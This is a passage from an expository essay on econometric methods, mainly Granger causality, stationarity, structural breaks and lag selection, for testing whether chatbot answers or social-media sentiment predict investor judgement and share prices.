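*The Social Signal* (Cookson, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason to treat sentiment and attention separately. The study covered about 1,500 US companies from 2012 to 2021 on Twitter, Seeking Alpha (a site for investment articles) and StockTwits (a social network for investors). Favourable sentiment predicted higher abnormal returns the next day. Heavy attention on StockTwits predicted lower abnormal returns, while attention on the other two platforms did not predict them. These results held after the researchers controlled for traditional news, company announcements and recent returns.

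On those findings, attention would point to a fall in price during any burst of messages on StockTwits, while sentiment would point to a rise if the messages were favourable and a fall if they were unfavourable. WS treats the two kinds of burst as equal and opposite. An analyst could avoid this by putting sentiment and attention into the regression as separate series and adding their product only if it improved the forecast further.

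### Followers and message counts on Twitter

Two researchers tested earlier claims that the mood of tweets predicts the stock market, and found a contrast much like the one on Yahoo Finance. They analysed about 100 million tweets from Germany, using a list of words for moods such as hopelessness and anger to calculate the share of positive mood in each day's tweets. Over 310 trading days in 2011 and early 2012, this index had no significant link with returns on the DAX, Germany's main share index, on any of the next four trading days.

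For a later sample, the researchers weighted each tweet by its author's number of followers, so a tweet from someone with 10,000 followers counted 10,000 times. Over 117 trading days, a 1% rise in the weighted index was followed by a DAX return 0.033 percentage points higher the next day, and the weighted index Granger-caused returns. The unweighted index again had no significant link to returns in the same period. This comparison avoids the timing problem of S and WS because both indices use the same tweets on the same days. However, establishing that the weighted index forecasts better would require a direct test of the difference, not just a significant result for one index and an insignificant result for the other. The 117-day record is also short.

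The German researchers tested their signal on new data from the following six months. They simulated buying a fund that tracked the DAX after the weighted index rose, and one that bet against the DAX after the weighted index fell. The strategy earned about 19% after trading fees, while the DAX rose 13.4%. They report this test only for the weighted index, so it does not show how much the follower counts contributed.

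Ranco and colleagues explain the Yahoo Finance result by supposing that readers recognise important news, so their clicks indicate which stories matter. The German researchers suppose instead that moods spread from popular accounts to their followers, but acknowledge that they cannot prove this. An improvement from attention weights is compatible with both explanations, so such weights cannot show whether a chatbot influenced its users.

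Weights do not appear at all in the main tests of a second Twitter study, whose lead author also led the work on Yahoo Finance. Ranco, Aleksovski and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of Twitter Sentiment on Stock Price Returns*, collected 1.5 million tweets about the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index over 15 months. Financial experts labelled more than 100,000 of them by hand, and the researchers trained a program on these labels to classify the rest. It agreed with the experts' labels 76% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. The researchers then calculated each day's polarity:

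polarity = (positive tweets − negative tweets) / (positive tweets + negative tweets)

Polarity measures the balance of opinion but not the amount of attention, so nine positive tweets and one negative tweet give the same polarity, 0.8, as 900 positive and 100 negative. WS does include the amount of attention, but it reduces the balance of opinion to a sign.

Polarity, the balance of opinion in the tweets, was a poor guide to the direction of prices. It Granger-caused returns for only 3 of the 30 companies, when chance alone would give one or two. Returns Granger-caused polarity for 10, so opinion on Twitter followed the price more often than it preceded it. The number of tweets was a modest guide to how far a price would move, and Granger-caused volatility for 10 companies.

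The results were different when the researchers looked only at days with unusually many tweets. They found 260 such peaks, many of them on days when companies announced earnings, and measured returns relative to the Dow Jones index. Prices tended to rise around peaks with mostly positive tweets and fall around the more negative ones, with a total abnormal return of about 1% to 2%. A similar but weaker pattern remained after they removed the days around earnings announcements.

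This supports a more limited version of the wisdom-of-the-crowd idea, in which a surge of attention marks the days when opinion and prices move together. It is not evidence of a useful forecast, because much of the price movement came on the day of the peak, and the researchers identified each peak by comparing it with the five days before and the five days after, which nobody could have done at the time. They acknowledge that a real forecasting test could use only current and past tweets.

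## From clicks on news to use of an AI system

An analyst can adapt the click-weighted signal to a chatbot, with little change to the formula, by replacing the articles with the chatbot's answers and the clicks with counts of use. The text of a news article doesn't depend on how many people click on it, but each chatbot answer responds to a user's question. Users therefore affect both the answers in the signal and their weights.

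### An average instead of a total

In the bus example, A was a total, so it grew with the number of questions. For a claim about influence, the average lean per answer is easier to interpret, and it avoids a problem with the Yahoo Finance signal, in which a busy hour could make a small lean look large. The analyst can still include the number of questions in the regression as a separate series.

If the questions fall into m topics, the usage-weighted average lean is

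A(t) = w₁(t) × s₁(t) + w₂(t) × s₂(t) + … + wₘ(t) × sₘ(t)

where sᵢ(t) is the average lean of the answers on topic i on day t, and wᵢ(t) is that topic's share of the day's questions. The shares add up to 1.

Suppose that every question about the bus company concerns either its orders or the risk of battery fires.

| Topic | Share of questions, Monday | Share of questions, Tuesday | Average lean, Monday | Average lean, Tuesday |
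|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| Battery fires | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

Monday's A is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.1. Tuesday's is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × (−0.3) = 0.5. These are the same averages as in the original example, but the topics make it possible to split the rise of 0.4 into two parts:

change in A = Σ w̄ᵢ × Δsᵢ + Σ s̄ᵢ × Δwᵢ

Here Σ means a sum over the topics, Δ is the change from Monday to Tuesday, and a bar marks the average of the two days. The first sum holds the weights fixed while the answers change, which gives 0.65 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.1. The second holds the answers fixed while the weights change, which gives 0.65 × 0.3 + (−0.35) × (−0.3) = 0.3.

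So three quarters of the rise came from people asking more about orders and less about fires. The chatbot's answers on each topic had shifted by just 0.1, but someone who saw only A might think they had become five times as positive about the company.

Even that 0.1 may not come from a change in the chatbot. Suppose that answers to neutrally worded questions about orders always have an average lean of 0.5, while answers to hopeful ones ("how big could this get?") average 0.9. If a quarter of the questions were hopeful on Monday and half on Tuesday, the average lean on orders would go from 0.6 to 0.7 without any change in how the chatbot answers a given question. When topics are broad, this kind of change in use looks like a change in answers.

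A researcher can avoid the problem by asking the chatbot the same questions in the same words every day. The resulting series changes only when the answers do, although some changes may be due to chance because a chatbot may answer the same question differently twice. This method needs no usage data except perhaps a single set of fixed weights. But it misses answers that depend on a user's earlier messages, and those answers may be the more persuasive ones.

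### An argument in four premises

An analyst who finds that A Granger-causes some series, and concludes that the chatbot influenced people's judgement, needs four premises:

1. A validly Granger-causes the chosen series.
2. That series measures judgement, not the outcome.
3. The gain in the forecast comes from the content of the answers, not from what users chose to ask.
4. Neither a common driver nor anticipation (people asking about something they already expect or plan to do) explains why A moves first.

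If all four hold, influence is the most plausible remaining explanation. If any one fails, the forecast may still be real, and even valuable, but it is only weak evidence of influence.

Premise 1 depends on statistical matters such as whether the series are stationary and how many lags the analyst tried. Premise 4 depends on what else was happening at the time, such as the false newspaper report. An analyst can often judge premises 2 and 3 before running any test, by looking at how each series was produced.

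### AI as a measuring instrument

The argument also assumes that people saw the AI's output. In a good deal of research that combines AI with markets, they did not.

One example is an index of small investors' mood that two economists at the European Central Bank built from posts on Reddit's investment forums. Metzler (2026) presented it in *Reading the room*, on the bank's blog, in November. In the working paper behind the index, *When the crowd speaks*, Wagner and Metzler had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 label each post as positive, negative or neutral. After discarding off-topic posts and uncertain labels, they had about 4.2 million posts from January 2015 to April 2026.

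They then weighted each post by the reaction it got:

weight = ln(1 + score) + ln(1 + comments)

The score is upvotes minus downvotes, and ln is the natural logarithm, which keeps a few very popular posts from dominating the rest. A post with a score of 100 and 50 comments has a weight of about 8.5. A post with a hundred times as much of each, a score of 10,000 and 5,000 comments, has a weight of about 17.7, roughly twice as high.

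The economists add up the weights of each day's positive posts and, separately, those of its negative posts. They express each total as a z-score, the number of standard deviations it is above or below its average over the previous 365 days. The index is the z-score for positive posts minus the z-score for negative posts. For publication they smooth it over seven days and report it weekly, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Study Links Reddit Sentiment Gauge With S&P 500 Returns* (2026). The tests in the working paper use daily values.

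This project uses GPT-5.1 to measure investors' opinions. Many of the posts are older than ChatGPT, so the labels cannot have affected the people who wrote them. Using a different model would have changed the index but not the investors' opinions. If the index predicts share prices, that may be evidence that Reddit users influence the market or know something about it, but it is not evidence that GPT-5.1 influences anyone. A headline such as "ChatGPT index predicts shares" would be easy to misread.

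Wagner and Metzler had GPT-5.1 label 73,669 posts ten more times, and the new sentiment labels matched the originals in 88.9% of comparisons. Most mismatches involved the neutral label, and only about 0.5% of comparisons paired a positive label with a negative one. Random errors like these usually make a real relationship harder to find. However, GPT-5.1's training data probably included accounts of what happened to these shares after many of the posts. If that hindsight affected the labels, the index would look like a better forecaster than it was.

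A study of influence also has to score the lean of thousands of answers, and a language model is the practical way to do it. AI is then both the subject of the study and the measuring instrument. If the chatbot's own model also does the scoring, an update to that model can change the answers and the scores together, and A may jump even when the answers have barely changed. It is safer to score the whole record with one fixed model.

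### Judgement, prices and trades

Premise 2 is harder to satisfy than it looks, because good measures of judgement are scarce. Wagner and Metzler had no detailed records of small investors' trades, so they instead tested whether their index helped to forecast prices. They regressed the level of the S&P 500, a broad index of large US companies, on five daily lags of itself, the Reddit index and a measure of expected volatility.

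The lags of the Reddit index were jointly significant (p = 0.001). After a one-point rise in the index, the S&P 500 was about 0.02 standard deviations higher the next day. In the same test, the next-day multiplier was smaller but still significant for Bitcoin, and insignificant for a basket of AI shares.

The working paper uses an estimate that small investors accounted for only about 17% of US share trading in early 2026. The S&P 500 therefore mostly reflects other people's judgement, and it also responds to news of outcomes such as company earnings. Yahoo Finance returns had the same drawback. Wagner and Metzler found no effect of their index on trading volume, and acknowledge that it is unclear how far the mood on Reddit turns into trades. That fits poorly with the working paper's statement that the index "drives part of market price dynamics". The blog post more carefully describes changes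 in the index as "associated with next-day market returns", a passage quoted in Reuters' *ECB economists turn to Reddit and AI to read investors’ mood* (2026).

A survey comes closer to measuring judgement. The American Association of Individual Investors asks its members every week whether they expect shares to rise or fall over the next six months. When Wagner and Metzler added the Reddit index to a forecast of the next week's survey, the typical error in 2024 and 2025 fell by about 1%. They had standardised the series with averages from the whole period, including the test years, so the real gain may be slightly smaller. Most of the association's members are over 50, while most Reddit users are much younger, so a chatbot could sway one group without affecting the other.

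Trades are a third candidate, and they can move in the opposite direction from opinions. *Social media sentiment and retail trading behaviour* (2026), by the European Union's financial markets regulator, ESMA, compares sentiment with small investors' trades. When sentiment was positive, investors sold more than they bought, and their completed trades made money. When opinions diverged, they bought more than they sold and lost money. ESMA suggests that investors may be locking in gains too early.

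If J is the balance of buying and selling, as in the bus example, a pattern like this would give favourable posts a negative multiplier, but readers may still have believed them. A rise in the share price might have cheered people up and let them sell at a profit. The money they made or lost is an outcome, and is weak evidence of what they believed when they traded.

For a study of chatbot influence, the best J would probably be a regular poll of the chatbot's users, with the same questions each time and their trades recorded separately. Such a series is not readily available.

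### What users put into the signal

Premise 3 is harder to satisfy because users supply the weights. Suppose the chatbot's answers never change, and their average lean is 0.6 on orders and −0.4 on battery fires. On Tuesday some investors hear that a city is about to order buses. They ask the chatbot about the company's orders, and on Wednesday they buy shares, as they had already planned to. The proportion of questions about orders rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so A rises from 0.1 to 0.4 a day before J rises.

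If this happens often enough, A will Granger-cause J even though the answers haven't changed. The information went from the users into the signal, which is the reverse of influence. A gain that appears only after weighting, as it did with the Yahoo Finance headlines, is a reason to suspect that this has happened.

The two-part split offers a way to check. Adding up the daily changes in each part gives two series, A_ans for changed answers and A_use for changed use. With one lag of each, the regression is

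J(t) = c + a × J(t−1) + b × A_ans(t−1) + d × A_use(t−1) + error

If b is zero and d is not, the gain comes from what people asked, and premise 3 fails. If b is not zero, premise 3 survives to the extent that the topics are narrow enough to separate answers from questions. The answers may still have changed because of the news, which is a matter for premise 4.

The check can also miss influence. A chatbot that ends its answers by suggesting a question about orders can steer people towards the favourable topic, but in the regression the result would be attributed to users. Answers that never change can also persuade people every day. A failure of premise 3 therefore removes the evidence for influence but is not evidence against it.

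Users may also dictate the lean. A person who asks for a glowing post about the bus company will get one, and its lean of +1 reflects the request more than the chatbot. Requests to produce something, rather than provide information, are common. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT this way at work as outside it. An analyst could reasonably leave such requests out of A.

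Real usage data give plenty of reasons to take premise 3 seriously. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) found that conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. These conversations would predict the next day's tax returns very well, but people went to Claude because of the deadline.

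Requests for investment advice take up a larger share of conversations at weekends, when stock exchanges are closed. Someone who decides on Saturday to buy shares and asks Claude about them that afternoon can't buy them until Monday. The question comes before the purchase because of the exchange's opening hours. An analyst would need to control for the day of the week in the regression, as Wagner and Metzler did.

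New products also change the usage weights. After OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026, requests involving images and other media rose to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages.

### What the AI companies publish

To calculate the split, an analyst needs the weights and the leans measured at short intervals. The two main public sources provide some of the weights but no leans.

OpenAI Signals is a set of statistics on ChatGPT use. The update described in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), dated 26 October, covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It includes free and paid individual plans but excludes business accounts and the coding tool Codex. The licence quoted in *Download data and methodology* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) lets anyone reuse and adapt the data with attribution.

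According to the data dictionary OpenAI published with the first release, the statistics come from a sample of 100,000 messages a month. Automatic classifiers sort the user's last message in each sampled conversation. OpenAI then adds random noise to protect privacy and publishes the results as shares or rankings, without total counts.

| | OpenAI Signals | Anthropic Economic Index |
|---|---|---|
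| Frequency of published data | Monthly, with quarterly country rankings | Monthly, with some daily and hourly charts |
| Sampling | 100,000 messages a month in the first release | Daily in the June 2026 edition, seven-day samples before |
| Main categories | Seven broad topics; work or not; asking, doing or expressing | Over 30 types of output; work, personal or coursework |
| Smoothing | Moving averages in some charts | Monthly aggregation |
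| Lean of answers | None | None |

Signals is far too coarse to track questions about the bus company. A question about the company's orders would probably fall under "Seeking information", along with recipes and shopping. If one ChatGPT message in a million concerned the company, a monthly sample of 100,000 messages would include one about every ten months.

The record is short, even for a subject as broad as one of the seven topics. July 2024 to September 2026 is 27 months, which leaves 25 to forecast with two lags. By the formula for the F-test, the signal would have to cut the squared error by about 26% to get a p-value below 0.05. In the example with 250 days, a cut of 4% was more than enough.

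Smoothing can also mislead anyone who copies numbers from a chart. In its report on the launch of Signals, OpenAI (2026) shows users' ages as a 28-day moving average, and the country charts from August use three-month averages. A three-month average for June includes April and May. Using it to forecast July would mix lags of one, two and three months, so the analyst could not tell which lag improved the forecast.

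Anthropic's data are closer to what a study of influence needs. The company now samples conversations continuously, so it can follow use by the hour, but it releases the underlying data by month. It also classifies what Claude produced. Explanations made up 17% of conversations, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. But these are types of output, so an explanation of why the bus company will thrive falls in the same category as one of why it will fail. In mid-November, Anthropic's public dashboard was still dated 26 June 2026.

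Data on which way responses lean are missing, but probably not for technical reasons. Anthropic already uses a classifier to estimate the reading level of Claude's responses, and a similar one could score whether a response was favourable to a company or a candidate. Ecker and colleagues obtained the sentiment of answers from a Chinese platform, so a company can share such data if it wants to.

Outside researchers may also be able to get this kind of data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed studies of Claude use, Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analysed the aggregated results. A request for daily leans and topic shares would suit that arrangement well, though the researchers would still depend on the company whose influence they were studying.

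### Use, exposure and belief

Even with perfect usage data, A would only record use, which is an indirect measure of what people read and an even less direct measure of what they believe.

A count of messages doesn't distinguish one person who sends forty messages about the bus company from forty people who send one each. Some users read only the first line of an answer. Increasingly, an AI agent works through a long task by itself, so nobody reads the intermediate output.

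An AI system's output can also reach many more people than use the system. Anthropic found that when people produce a blog post with Claude Code, its tool for programming and other longer tasks, the median session contains a single human prompt. If 10,000 people read the resulting post, a usage count still records only one session. Posts and articles like these could influence public opinion more than private conversations do, but A would give them almost no weight.

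Users may also read an answer without being persuaded by it. An investor who already likes the company may ask about it to enjoy hearing good news. Another may read a favourable answer, distrust it and sell. The answer counts as +1 in both cases.

Linking each user's records to their survey answers avoids part of this problem. Anthropic did this for about 9,700 Claude users, taking up to 20 sessions from each between mid-May and early June 2026. People who handed whole tasks to Claude more often were more optimistic about how AI would affect their pay and job prospects over the next year.

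Good experiences with Claude may have made them optimistic, or optimists may be readier to hand over their work. Anthropic found that the link remained after adjusting for how long people had been using Claude, but could not rule out the second explanation. The respondents were also not typical of the public, since about 30% worked in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers. The survey recorded each person's views only once, so it cannot show whether the optimism or the heavy use came first. Asking the same people again every few months would help show the order, though a user who grows more optimistic for other reasons may also start handing over more work.

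## Stationarity, trends and changes of model

A correctly computed F can still give a misleading p-value, because the usual formula assumes that both series are stationary, meaning that their mean, variance and dependence on their own past stay the same over time. When they are stationary, chance resemblances between A and J tend to cancel out as the record gets longer. When they drift, a single long chance resemblance can dominate the record.

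### Unrelated random walks

The simplest drifting series is a random walk, in which each value is the one before it plus a random step:

J(t) = J(t−1) + random step

Someone who tosses a coin every day to decide whether to step left or right will typically be about 10 steps from the start after 100 days and 20 steps after 400. They will often spend long stretches on one side of the start. Two people who do this independently will often seem to move together, or in opposite directions, for months.

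Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, measured how often this produces a false relationship in a regression. They generated independent random walks, each 50 steps long, and used some of them to explain another. They did this 100 times for each number of explanatory series, then repeated it with the steps instead of the walks. The table shows how often a test at the 5% level found a relationship.

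| Unrelated explanatory series | Found a relationship, walks | Found a relationship, steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 8% |
| 3 | 93% | 2% |
| 5 | 96% | 6% |

Economists call a false finding of this kind a spurious regression. Granger and Newbold also cite an analysis that used the money stock and one category of spending to explain British consumption from 1947 to 1962. The regression seemed to explain 99% of the variation when it used the levels of these variables, but none when it used their yearly changes.

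### What J's own past corrects

The three-quarters error rate in these simulations does not apply to Granger's test, which includes J's own past values. The simulations related each walk only to the other's value at the same moment. Yesterday's value of a random walk accounts for everything in today's value except the latest step, and the steps of two unrelated walks are also unrelated. Including J's past therefore removes most of the problem.

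McCallum similarly argues in *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?* that spurious regressions usually leave errors that each closely resemble the one before, which a careful researcher would notice and correct. In his simulations of several typical cases, the corrected tests gave false findings at very nearly the intended rate.

Some of the problem remains, however, because a fitted regression tends to put the multiplier on yesterday's J slightly below 1, its true value for a random walk. That leaves a little of J's drift in the errors, which A can help to explain if it happens to have drifted too. F then has a non-standard distribution, so the usual p-value is wrong. *On spurious Granger causality* (He and Maekawa, 2001) derives such distributions, runs simulations, and reports that the F-test often indicates Granger causality between independent series when one or both are non-stationary.

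How often spurious causality appears depends on the details of the regression. Cook (2008), in *Further analysis of spurious causality*, found that cases reported shortly before then depended heavily on leaving out deterministic terms, such as a constant or a time trend. The constant c in the formulas for the bus company is therefore a useful safeguard. Which series drifts also matters. If J is stationary and A is an unrelated random walk, the usual test is still valid in a long record, according to a review of *The spurious effect of unit roots on vector autoregressions*.

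### Unit roots, differencing and cointegration

Suppose J(t) = ρ × J(t−1) + shock. If ρ is 0.9, about 35% of a shock remains after ten days, and this remainder soon fades. If ρ is 1, the whole shock remains permanently, and the series has a unit root. A random walk is the simplest example.

*grangersearch* (2026), which describes software for running Granger tests on many pairs of series, advises researchers to check for stationarity first. Two common checks are the augmented Dickey-Fuller test, which starts by assuming that the series has a unit root, and the KPSS test, which starts by assuming that it is stationary. With a year of daily data, neither test can reliably distinguish a ρ of 0.99 from a ρ of 1.

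The usual remedy for a unit root is differencing, which replaces each value with the change since the previous value. If small investors hold 1,000,000 of the bus company's shares on Monday, 1,020,000 on Tuesday and 1,015,000 on Wednesday, the differenced series is +20,000, −5,000. A series that becomes stationary after differencing once is integrated of order 1, and one that is already stationary is integrated of order 0.

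Differencing discards information about levels. Suppose the number of people who ask the chatbot about the company each week and the number of small shareholders both wander, but shareholders usually number about twice the people asking. The two series are then cointegrated, meaning that each has a unit root but a combination of them, shareholders minus twice the number of people asking, is stationary.

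One week the number of people asking rises from 10,000 to 15,000 and stays there, while the number of shareholders is still 20,000. The gap of 10,000 suggests that the number of shareholders will rise for some time. But a regression on differences with two lags contains only the latest two weekly changes, and by the third week after the rise, these no longer include it. An analyst who differences the data could easily miss a chatbot that persuades people slowly. An error-correction model avoids this by including the gap as well as the past changes.

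Differencing can also leave the p-values wrong. When Granger and Newbold added noise to their random walks and then took differences, the test still gave false findings about twice as often as it should have. They recommended modelling both levels and changes and comparing the results.

### The Toda-Yamamoto procedure

In 1995 the econometricians Hiro Toda and Taku Yamamoto published a way to test the original levels without first deciding whether the series are cointegrated:

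1. Find d, the highest order of integration of any series in the regression. If J is stationary and A has one unit root, d is 1.
2. Choose p, the number of lags the forecast needs.
3. Fit the regression to the original, undifferenced series, with p + d lags of each.
4. Test only the first p lags of A. The last d lags stay in both the restricted and the unrestricted regression.

With p = 2 and d = 1, the analyst uses three lags of A and J and tests whether b₁ and b₂ are both zero, without testing b₃.

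The case of p = 1 and d = 1 shows why the extra lag helps. The two terms for A can be rearranged as

b₁A(t−1) + b₂A(t−2) = b₁[A(t−1) − A(t−2)] + (b₁ + b₂)A(t−2)

On the right-hand side, b₁ multiplies a daily change, which is stationary even when A is a random walk, and the untested lag accounts for the level of A. A test of b₁ alone therefore has its usual distribution in a long record.

The extra lag in the Toda-Yamamoto test can also absorb a real effect. Estima's *Toda-Yamamoto Causality Test*, by Thomas Doan, shows this with 1,000 simulated pairs of cointegrated series, each 500 observations long. One series was a random walk, and the other closed 2.5% of the gap between them at every step. The Toda-Yamamoto test detected this relationship only about 10% of the time, although a useless signal would pass 5% of the time. The ordinary test on levels detected it about 80% of the time. The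 Toda-Yamamoto test usually missed it because yesterday's value of a random walk is so close to the value two days ago that removing yesterday's value hardly harms the forecast.

Doan considers the procedure fundamentally flawed. Bauer and Maynard (2010), in *Persistence-Robust Surplus-Lag Granger Causality Testing*, agree that it loses the most power when series are cointegrated, but they find the loss quite moderate in many other cases. They recommend a version of it as a check on more powerful tests. When they tested whether gaps between forward and current exchange rates forecast currency returns, the p-value rose from 0.0054 or less to 0.0103. A result that remains significant under the procedure is more credible, but a null result is weak evidence against a slow, long-run link.

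### Growth, limits and cycles in AI use

Usage data can drift for reasons unrelated to the bus company. If a chatbot doubles its number of users in a year, the number of questions about most subjects will probably rise. *Spurious Granger Causalities in Integrated Autoregressive Moving Average Processes* shows that if questions rise along a steady trend while J follows an unrelated random walk, F grows in proportion to the length of the record, so gathering more data makes a false finding more likely. An analyst can add a time trend to both regressions, first taking the logarithm of the counts if use grows by a similar percentage each month.

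Using the average lean, or each topic's share of questions, avoids most of the growth. A share cannot drift without limit because it stays between 0 and 1, but one that rises slowly from 0.2 to 0.6 over a year may look much like a random walk within that year. *Spurious regressions with stationary series* (Granger, Hyung and Jeon, 2001) found spurious regressions, whatever the sample size, between unrelated stationary series that depended strongly on their own past. Lags of J help here for the same reason they help with random walks.

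Use also varies by day of the week. Weekend requests to Claude for investment advice, for example, may come before purchases only because the stock exchange is closed. To remove this pattern, the analyst can add to both regressions a column for every trading day but one, set to 1 on that day and 0 on other days. The test then depends on whether A was unusually high for that day of the week.

A regression can include a column for term time, but a one-year record contains only a few terms. If small investors happened to buy heavily in two of them, there would be little data to show it was a coincidence.

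### A new model on the same day

A new AI model can change both the answers and the number of people asking on the day it is released. Even a single jump can make the test give a wrong result if J happens to jump on the same day.

Suppose A is the average lean of the chatbot's answers about the bus company. For 100 days, A varies randomly around 0.1 and J varies randomly around 0. On day 101 the operator releases a model that gives more positive answers, and A begins to vary around 0.3. On the same day, by coincidence, a broker starts a savings plan that buys the company's shares every morning, and J begins to vary around 0.2. The random variation has a standard deviation of 0.1 in both series throughout, and none of it carries over from one day to the next. Yesterday's A therefore does not help forecast J within either 100-day period.

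An analyst who doesn't know about either event fits one regression to all 200 forecast days. Apart from small chance differences, the results are

without A: forecast of J = 0.05 + 0.5 × J(t−1)

with A: forecast of J = 0.33 × J(t−1) + 0.33 × A(t−1)

Adding A reduces the average squared error by 11%, from 0.0150 to 0.0133. F is about 25, and the p-value is less than two in a million.

The improvement is real, but it does not come from influence. Knowing whether day 101 has passed helps forecast today's J. Yesterday's J is an imperfect clue to this, because a value of 0.1 is equally likely in either period. Yesterday's A is another imperfect clue, so using both improves the forecast.

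| Test on the 200 days | Typical F | Typical p-value |
|---|---|---|
| One lag of each series | 25 | Below 0.000002 |
| Toda-Yamamoto, with p = 1 and d = 1 | 8 | 0.005 |
| One lag of each, plus a column for the jump | 1 | Above 0.05 in 95% of records |

The column in the last row is 0 up to day 100 and 1 from day 101. With that column in both regressions, A does not improve the prediction of J. The Toda-Yamamoto procedure still gives a false finding because its extra lags also indicate the date only imperfectly. This fits the limits Bauer and Maynard give for their method, which can handle unmodelled jumps in the mean of A but requires the analyst to model any jumps in J.

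Testing the forecasts on new data would not expose the mistake. If the analyst used the two formulas to forecast the next 60 days, the one with A would again have about 11% less squared error. J now averages 0.2, and the forecasts average 0.17 with A and 0.15 without it.

Differencing would work in this example, because it turns each jump into a one-day spike. The spikes happen on the same day, so the one in A comes too late to help forecast the one in J. But if a new model makes the number of users grow faster from then on, the differenced series will jump to a higher level. Ventosa-Santaulària and Vera-Valdés (2008), in *Granger-Causality in the presence of structural breaks*, prove that unmodelled breaks can produce false findings of Granger causality between independent series even after differencing. In their simulations of undifferenced series with broken trends, the test found Granger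 causality in 99% of pairs with only 50 observations. That figure probably exaggerates the danger in ordinary use, because their regressions have no constant, so the other series can improve the forecast just by supplying an average level.

An analyst can easily add columns for jumps when the dates are known. AI companies announce their main releases but may also update a model without announcing it. Asking the chatbot a fixed set of questions every day would help an analyst spot those updates. However, the column removes the whole jump in J, whatever caused it. If the cheerful model had caused the extra buying, the column would have removed that influence from the test too.

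### Relations that change

A new model may also change how J responds to A. Investors might follow the chatbot's answers at first, then grow suspicious and tend to do the opposite. *Vector autoregressive-based Granger causality test in the presence of instabilities* (Rossi and Wang, 2019) gives an example in which the multiplier on the first series is 2/3 for the first third of the record and −1/3 for the rest. The multiplier averages zero, so the ordinary test does not detect that the first series helps to forecast the second throughout.

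Their alternative test has the null hypothesis that the multipliers are zero at all times. It combines the average multiplier over the whole record with the difference between the multipliers before and after a possible break. The test repeats this for every possible break date except those in the first and last 15% of the record, which would leave too little data on one side.

Rossi and Wang applied four versions of this test to 168 quarters of US data. Interest rates did not Granger-cause inflation in the ordinary test (p = 0.22), but they did in three of the four new versions, with p-values of 0.03 or less. Searching over dates also makes a steady relationship harder to detect. Unemployment Granger-caused inflation in the ordinary test (p = 0.01), but the four new versions gave p-values between 0.06 and 0.08.

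The test would not have helped with the savings plan, because it allows for changes in the multipliers on A but not in the average level of J. With 250 days of data, it would also miss any break in roughly the first and last 37 days, and an AI company may well have released a model in one of those periods.

Another option is to divide the record at the break and test each part. *sysbreak* (2026), which describes software for finding breaks, does this with house prices and national income. House prices did not Granger-cause income from 1960 to early 1985 (p = 0.088), but they did from then until 2009 (p = 0.005). Each part has about 100 quarters, so the rise in F from 2.9 to 8.0 suggests that the link became stronger.

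Splitting the record at each change of model requires a lot of data. The 4% reduction in squared error gave a p-value of 0.007 over 250 days, but the same reduction over 125 days would give 0.09. If four new models had split the 250 days into five equal parts, the same reduction would give a p-value of 0.40 in each part.

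## Lags, sampling intervals and repeated tests

An analyst with stationary series still has to decide how many lags to use, how often to measure A and J, and which dates to include. Each choice can change the p-value. If the analyst tries many combinations and reports only the one with the lowest p-value, even a useless signal has a good chance of passing the test at the 5% level.

### Choosing the number of lags

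Using too few lags can produce a false finding. Suppose that small investors who buy shares in the bus company on Monday ask the chatbot hopeful questions about it on Tuesday and often buy more shares on Wednesday. The chatbot's answers have no effect on them. An analyst who uses one lag forecasts Wednesday's J from Tuesday's J and Tuesday's A. Tuesday's A improves the forecast because it reflects Monday's buying, which the regression otherwise leaves out.

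The false finding can be strong. Suppose J has a correlation of 0.5 with its value two days earlier and none with yesterday's, and half of the variation in A comes from the previous day's buying. With one lag, adding A lowers the squared error by 12.5%, which gives an F of about 35 over 250 days. With two lags, the regression already includes J from two days earlier, and A adds nothing.

Using too many lags weakens the test. In the original example, two lags of A lowered the squared error by 4% over 250 days, and the p-value was 0.007. If the analyst had used ten lags, and the other eight predicted no better than random noise, the p-value would have been about 0.07.

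Analysts often choose with an information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra lags. *grangersearch* gives the two most common, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), as

AIC = log|Σ| + 2LK² / T

BIC = log|Σ| + LK² × log(T) / T

where L is the number of lags, K is the number of series, T is the number of observations, and |Σ| is a single measure of the size of the forecast errors in all the series. The analyst calculates the score for each L and picks the lowest. With A and J over 250 days, one more lag has to reduce |Σ| by about 3% to improve the AIC and by about 8% to improve the BIC, so the BIC tends to choose fewer lags.

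Neither score guarantees that the chosen regression is adequate, so the analyst should also check whether its errors are correlated with earlier errors. If they are, the regression is missing something, perhaps a longer lag, and the F-test is unreliable.

Bruns and Stern (2015), in *Meta-Granger Causality Testing*, note that in small and moderate samples the result of a Granger causality test depends heavily on the number of lags. In a later article, *Lag length selection and p-hacking in Granger causality testing*, they simulate the testing process, including p-hacking, in which researchers select significant results for publication. When a model has few degrees of freedom, information criteria tend to choose too many lags, which tends to produce false findings of Granger causality.

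In the example where extra lags raised the p-value, the number of lags did not depend on the data. An information criterion, by contrast, adds a lag because it fits this particular record well. If that fit is a chance match between J and an earlier value of A, the F-test will count the same match as evidence. Publishing only significant results makes the problem worse.

In tests that add extra lags to the regression but leave them out of the test itself, such as the Toda-Yamamoto procedure, it is still safer to include too many lags than too few. *High-Dimensional Granger Causality for Climatic Attribution* (2023) explains that if the analyst starts with too few, the extra lags have to make up for the missing ones, and the procedure fails.

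Analysts can also run the test with several numbers of lags and see whether the result holds, which *grangersearch* does automatically. This is a sensible check as long as they publish every result. But the tests overlap a great deal, so passing at two, three and four lags is much weaker evidence than passing three independent tests.

### Days, weeks and months

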